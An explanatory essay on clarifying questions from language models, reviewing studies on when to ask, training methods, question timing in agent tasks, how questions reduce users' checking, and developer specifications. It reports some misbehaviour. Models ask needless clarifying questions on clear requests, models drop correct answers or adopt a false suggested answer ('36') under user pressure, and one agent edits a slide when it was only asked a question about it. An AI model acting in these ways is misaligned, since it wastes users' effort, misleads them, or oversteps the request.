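The model could have exposed the misunderstanding about Ruth's korma by asking, "Is anyone allergic to nuts, or would they just rather avoid them?" A clarifying question is one that a model asks before answering to find out what the user wants. It can catch a misreading before the model acts on it, but the model first has to detect that the request has more than one reading, and the user still has to check the answer.

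### When a question is worth asking

Almost every request leaves something open, so a model that asked about everything would never finish. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of someone who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. They value a question by how much its answer would improve the result:

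value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, weigh this gain against the effort of answering.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 25 percent chance that one of Ruth's guests is allergic to nuts. A recipe with nuts loses 100 points if someone is allergic. A nut-free recipe loses 1 point if nobody is, because it tastes slightly worse. If the model doesn't ask, it should choose the nut-free recipe, which loses 0.75 points on average. Asking would save those 0.75 points, but if interrupting Ruth loses 1 point, the model shouldn't ask. Now suppose the nut-free recipe loses 10 points if nobody is allergic, because the only safe paste is on the other side of town. Asking would then save 7.5 points on average, so the model should ask.

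A question is most useful when the possible readings call for different actions and guessing wrong is expensive either way.

### Teaching models to ask

Training a model on people's preferences between single replies can discourage questions, because a question's benefit only appears in the next turn. As an early remedy, *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) based the preferences on two turns instead of one, which improved the model's answers and helped it judge when to ask. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models that get no reward for reducing uncertainty tend to ask safe, generic questions that reveal little.

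M R and colleagues made the missing information itself the reward:

1. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details and hid up to 15 of them. A language model turned the remaining details into an ordinary request for a picture.
2. The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, put questions to a simulated user. The simulated user knew the full description but had instructions to answer only what the assistant asked.
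3. The assistant then wrote its own full description. Another model checked how many of the hidden details it contained, and the assistant's reward was that share.

When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. When it could ask no questions, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after training, so the gain came from asking better questions.

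The researchers then tested the assistant on 76 people, who tried to reproduce a photograph by describing it and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, people answered 2.8 questions per picture, versus 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. The trained assistant's questions were longer, so people read and wrote more text overall. Answering questions brought the picture closer to the photograph with both assistants, but the improvement was about twice as large with the trained one (0.016 versus 0.009, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1). These people could look up every answer in the photograph in front of them, which isn't possible for someone who hasn't yet decided what they want.

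In programming, the number of questions matters less than whether the user can answer them. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed information from descriptions of software problems and gave them to a coding agent. A separate model could first question a simulated user who had the full description. These are the results for 250 problems:

| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
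|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained for the purpose | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full description | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI made up three-quarters of the drop in solved problems caused by missing information (14.4 of 19.2 percentage points). It solved only three more problems than GPT-5 but asked 41 percent fewer questions. When the researchers trained a version without rewarding questions that users could answer, it solved 24.4 percent of the problems, hardly more than with no questions. Most users can copy an error message, but few can explain the order in which a program's internal components run. Even CLARITI often misjudged what users could answer, since the full description answered only about 37 percent of its questions.

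A model also has to leave clear requests alone. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use the example of a question about a company's losses that doesn't say which year it means, when the table lists both 2018 and 2019. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

reward = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

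A fixed copy of the model calculates both probabilities, so the standard doesn't shift as the model learns. The model also gets a bonus for asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous. It loses the same amount if it fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one.

An untrained model answering questions about financial tables scored 0.31 for accuracy when it always answered at once and 0.18 when it always asked for clarification first. When it could choose, it asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. The trained model scored 0.80 and asked for clarification on 87 percent of the ambiguous questions and 26 percent of the clear ones.

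That is a large improvement, but only about 16 percent of the questions in the collection were ambiguous. For every 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about three-fifths of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Checks for false premises cause needless corrections for the same reason.

### Asking in time

An agent on a long task can also ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe an agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters and not calendar quarters. To measure the cost of such delays, they gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at fixed points in the work. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on one set of tasks:

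| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal lost most of its value early in the task, because nearly every later step depends on the goal. Information about a missing data source stayed useful for longer, because agents could partly work out the source themselves. Near the end, supplying it seems to have done more harm than good, perhaps because the agent had to fit it to work already done. For some kinds of information, the figures are based on as few as five tasks. On a set of coding tasks, supplying a missing rule still helped after 90 percent of the work was done.

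Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which the agents could ask clarifying questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, with their first questions coming, on average, about halfway through the work. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The agents that did ask usually did so too late to correct a mistaken goal. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

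Waiting for a person to answer can also delay work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that searches for the missing information itself leaves that person free to help with the other tasks, and an agent that asks can keep working until the answer comes.

### What being asked does to the user

All of these studies measure whether questions improve the model's work. In *Is That Clear?*, published in November 2026, Chengbo Zheng and colleagues tested how clarifying questions affect the person who answers them. They gave 180 people everyday decisions to make. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's reply, and the other half saw the reply straight away.

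Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a free choice. For example, someone buying a smart lock needed it installed within a week but could fit it themselves or have someone else do it. The questions covered only the free choices. Every participant dealt with three decisions, and one reply met all the requirements while the other two each broke one. In the lock example, the faulty reply respected the person's wish to fit the lock themselves but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

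| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Time spent evaluating it afterwards | 81 seconds | 60 seconds | Yes |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
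| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Accepted the faulty paragraph | 57% | 66% | No |
| Named the broken requirement when asking for changes | 38% | 30% | No |
| Said later that they had noticed it | 50% | 40% | No |
| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Found the reply useful (out of 7) | 5.4 | 5.6 | No |
| Found it mentally demanding to evaluate (out of 7) | 3.8 | 3.6 | No |

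General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly either. Participants who had answered questions were more satisfied and more confident about using the replies unchanged. For faulty replies alone, the difference in confidence wasn't significant.

The questions helped by reducing how often people asked for changes to suit their own tastes, from 19 percent of cases to 11. This also makes the acceptance figures harder to interpret. In the group without questions, the assistant picked at random among the choices the request left open, so some people may have sent back a faulty reply only because they wanted a different option. The gap between acceptance of correct and faulty replies was about the same in both groups, at 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. So the questions made people more willing to accept replies in general, but these figures don't show that people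 became worse at telling correct replies from faulty ones.

The stronger evidence comes from within the group that answered questions. When the fault was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, people accepted the reply 60 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent when it was elsewhere. They also named the broken requirement less often (23 percent compared with 37). People who had answered no questions accepted the reply 39 percent of the time, which is close to 43 percent, so most of the extra acceptance occurred when the fault was in something the assistant had asked about. The time people spent reviewing the reply didn't depend on where the fault was.

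Suspicion alone rarely changed what people did. People who only suspected that something was wrong accepted the faulty paragraph 90 percent of the time, almost as often as those who noticed nothing (92 percent). Those who said afterwards that they had noticed the specific fault accepted the paragraph 24 percent of the time.

Questions can still reduce the number of faults that users accept, but with acceptance rising from 39 to 52 percent, they would have to prevent more than a quarter of the faults (1 − 39/52 = 0.25). For faults in the matters the questions touch, acceptance rises to 60 percent, so the questions would have to prevent more than a third (1 − 39/60 = 0.35). CLARITI's questions reduced the agent's failures from about 78 to 63 percent of problems, or by just under a fifth. This is only a rough comparison, because the acceptance figures are for everyday advice and CLARITI's are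 for code.

### Why being asked can feel like being understood

When a shop assistant asks whether you will fit the lock yourself, you assume he is thinking about the installation and would mention a two-week wait. You expect him to use your answer, and a person who considers how you will fit a lock will probably also consider when. A model can use the answer without checking the date. Ruth's chatbot could similarly have asked how hot she wanted the curry and then recommended a suitably hot paste containing cashews.

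Zheng and colleagues offer a related explanation based on grounding. When someone answers a question and gets a reply that reflects the answer, the whole matter can seem settled even though only one part of it is. This would explain why people felt better understood, reported fewer requirements to keep track of and saw less need to double-check, although they didn't trust the assistant significantly more in general.

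However, the replies also matched what people had just asked for, and people may look less closely at a paragraph that suits them. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of being asked. Familiarity could also explain some of the faster reading, because participants had already thought about two of the three parts. Researchers could separate the effects by having some people state their preferences in their first message and others give the same preferences in answer to questions, then showing both groups identical replies. They could also ask participants what they thought the assistant had checked. Anyone who took a question about installation as a sign that the assistant had checked the delivery date would have misread the question.

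The researchers propose two remedies but tested neither. The assistant could show users which requirements it has checked and which parts of its reply merely follow their preferences. It could also check its own work more carefully on the matters it has asked about, because users are likely to check those less.

### When the user corrects the model

If neither the question nor the check catches a misreading, the user can still object later. In a study from April 2026, Lachenmaier and colleagues tested how five models respond to objections. They gave each model 2,511 maths problems that had an answer and 2,600 that didn't, such as one about rows containing minus six crayons each. After every answer, they tried three follow-ups, each in a separate copy of the conversation: "Are you sure?", a question about whether the specific answer was correct, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because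 it was never the right answer.

These are the results for the problems that had an answer. The ranges cover the three follow-ups.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Over 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, 70B version) | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | Up to 62% |

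GPT-4o and Phi-4 usually kept their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek corrected most of its mistakes but also abandoned many right answers. Because it had answered 95 percent of these problems correctly at first, asking "Are you sure?" on 1,000 of them would fix about 33 of its 50 wrong answers and make it drop about 410 of its 950 right ones. The correction rates for GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Claude are less certain than the rest of the table because these models made so few mistakes on the solvable problems (only about 50 for Claude).

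The problems without an answer were harder for every model. The models usually answered anyway, although Claude and GPT-4o mostly mentioned that something was wrong with the question. All except GPT-4o tended to accept the suggestion of 36. Claude answered 36 in 1,127 cases, although suggestions had hardly changed its answers to the solvable problems. In an ordinary conversation, someone who suggests 36 might know a fact that the problem left out, but a careful listener would ask what it was.

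These follow-ups gave the models either no new information or a false suggestion. Someone who says "I meant that there can't be any nuts at all" gives the model new information, so it should accept the correction. The experiment didn't include such corrections, but earlier research that Lachenmaier and colleagues summarise found that GPT models often failed to take users' corrections into account properly. A user who wants to correct a misreading should still say what they meant, because "Are you sure?" doesn't identify the mistake.

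### Showing the user what the model understood

A model asks a clarifying question only if it detects an ambiguity, and Ruth's chatbot apparently detected none. Restating every request before acting could reveal a misreading the chatbot hadn't detected, but only if the restatement used different words from hers. "You'd like a nut-free korma for thirty" repeats her request and fits both readings, whereas "I'll take out the almonds and cashews, but I won't check the ready-made paste" would have shown her the misreading.

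Stating assumptions in the answer works in a similar way and needs no extra turn. It suits quick tasks, where the model can try again if an assumption is wrong. When an agent works for an hour before answering, the user sees its assumptions too late to save the work.

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clarifying question | A gap that the model has noticed | A misreading that the model has no doubt about | An extra turn, and perhaps less checking afterwards |
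| Restating the request before acting | A misreading the model has no doubt about | A misreading that the restatement doesn't reveal | A pause before every task, including the clear ones |
| Stating assumptions in the answer | A choice the user wouldn't have made | Assumptions the model doesn't recognise as assumptions | More to read, and wasted work if the assumption is wrong |

None of the experiments above tested the last two remedies, so their entries are inferred from how the remedies work. Users might also skim a restatement, or it might make them feel so well understood that they check the result less, as Zheng's participants did after answering questions. Prompts that spell out the user's implied intention help only if the model infers it correctly.

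Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, argue that Grice's maxim of relevance already requires a model to seek clarification, because it can't give a relevant reply to a message it may have misunderstood. In their example, a user asks what it costs to own a home and then writes, "Oh sorry, I meant tax". A good reply asks whether the user means the tax on buying a home or the yearly property tax. The paper also adds two maxims to Grice's for conversations with AI: benevolence, which concerns harmful content, and transparency about what the model knows and can do.

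Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the Gricean Maxims to a Human-LLM Interaction Cycle*, turned the maxims into proposals for interfaces. They ran four workshops with ten people (two communication experts, four designers and four frequent users of language models), who went through real conversations turn by turn. The workshops produced 102 ideas, which the researchers grouped into nine recommendations. Several could expose a misreading:

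- Before starting, the model shows how it will divide up the task, and the user approves or changes the plan.
- The model highlights the parts of its output that need attention, such as what it has changed.
- The user can see and edit what the model remembers from the conversation.
- The model asks for more context when a request is ambiguous.

A plan is a detailed restatement, and it comes early enough to prevent wasted work. The interruptions in the SWE-chat logs suggest that some programmers read plans. The highlighting would have helped Ruth less, because it would have drawn her attention to the missing almonds and away from the paste, which the model hadn't changed.

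Another of the nine recommendations is that models should explain their reasoning so that users can judge how reliable the answers are. But in the experiment with the fictitious model Theta, explanations increased agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones. The workshops show what experienced users and designers would like, but nobody has yet tested whether an interface built on the nine recommendations leads to fewer misunderstandings.

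### Developers' written rules

Developers also write down how their models should interpret requests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. It includes guidance to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Treating Ruth's requirement as a mere wish would be too literal, and also removing the cream would be too liberal.

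The rule names both errors but doesn't help a model recognize which one it is about to make. When a programmer asked why a slide was in landscape format, the agent changed the slide, and it could have defended that reading as sensibly non-literal. Anthropic deliberately accepts this kind of vagueness. When it announced the constitution, it argued that models need to understand the reasons behind a principle to apply it in new situations, though it acknowledged that specific rules are more predictable and easier to test.

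OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In early 2025 its guidelines included "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to a list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) warns of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes the files. It says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". An August 2026 update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to *Model Release Notes* (OpenAI, 2026).

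"As appropriate" doesn't specify when a model should ask, which CIGAsk and similar methods are meant to calculate. The sessions that Gulati and colleagues ran used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out before Anthropic's constitution, so they can't show whether the constitution changed anything. To test such a rule, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with the rule and one without, and give both the same requests from people whose needs the researchers had recorded beforehand. Some of those requests should look as clear as Ruth's did, because a model that sees only one reading can follow a rule to ask when in doubt without ever asking.
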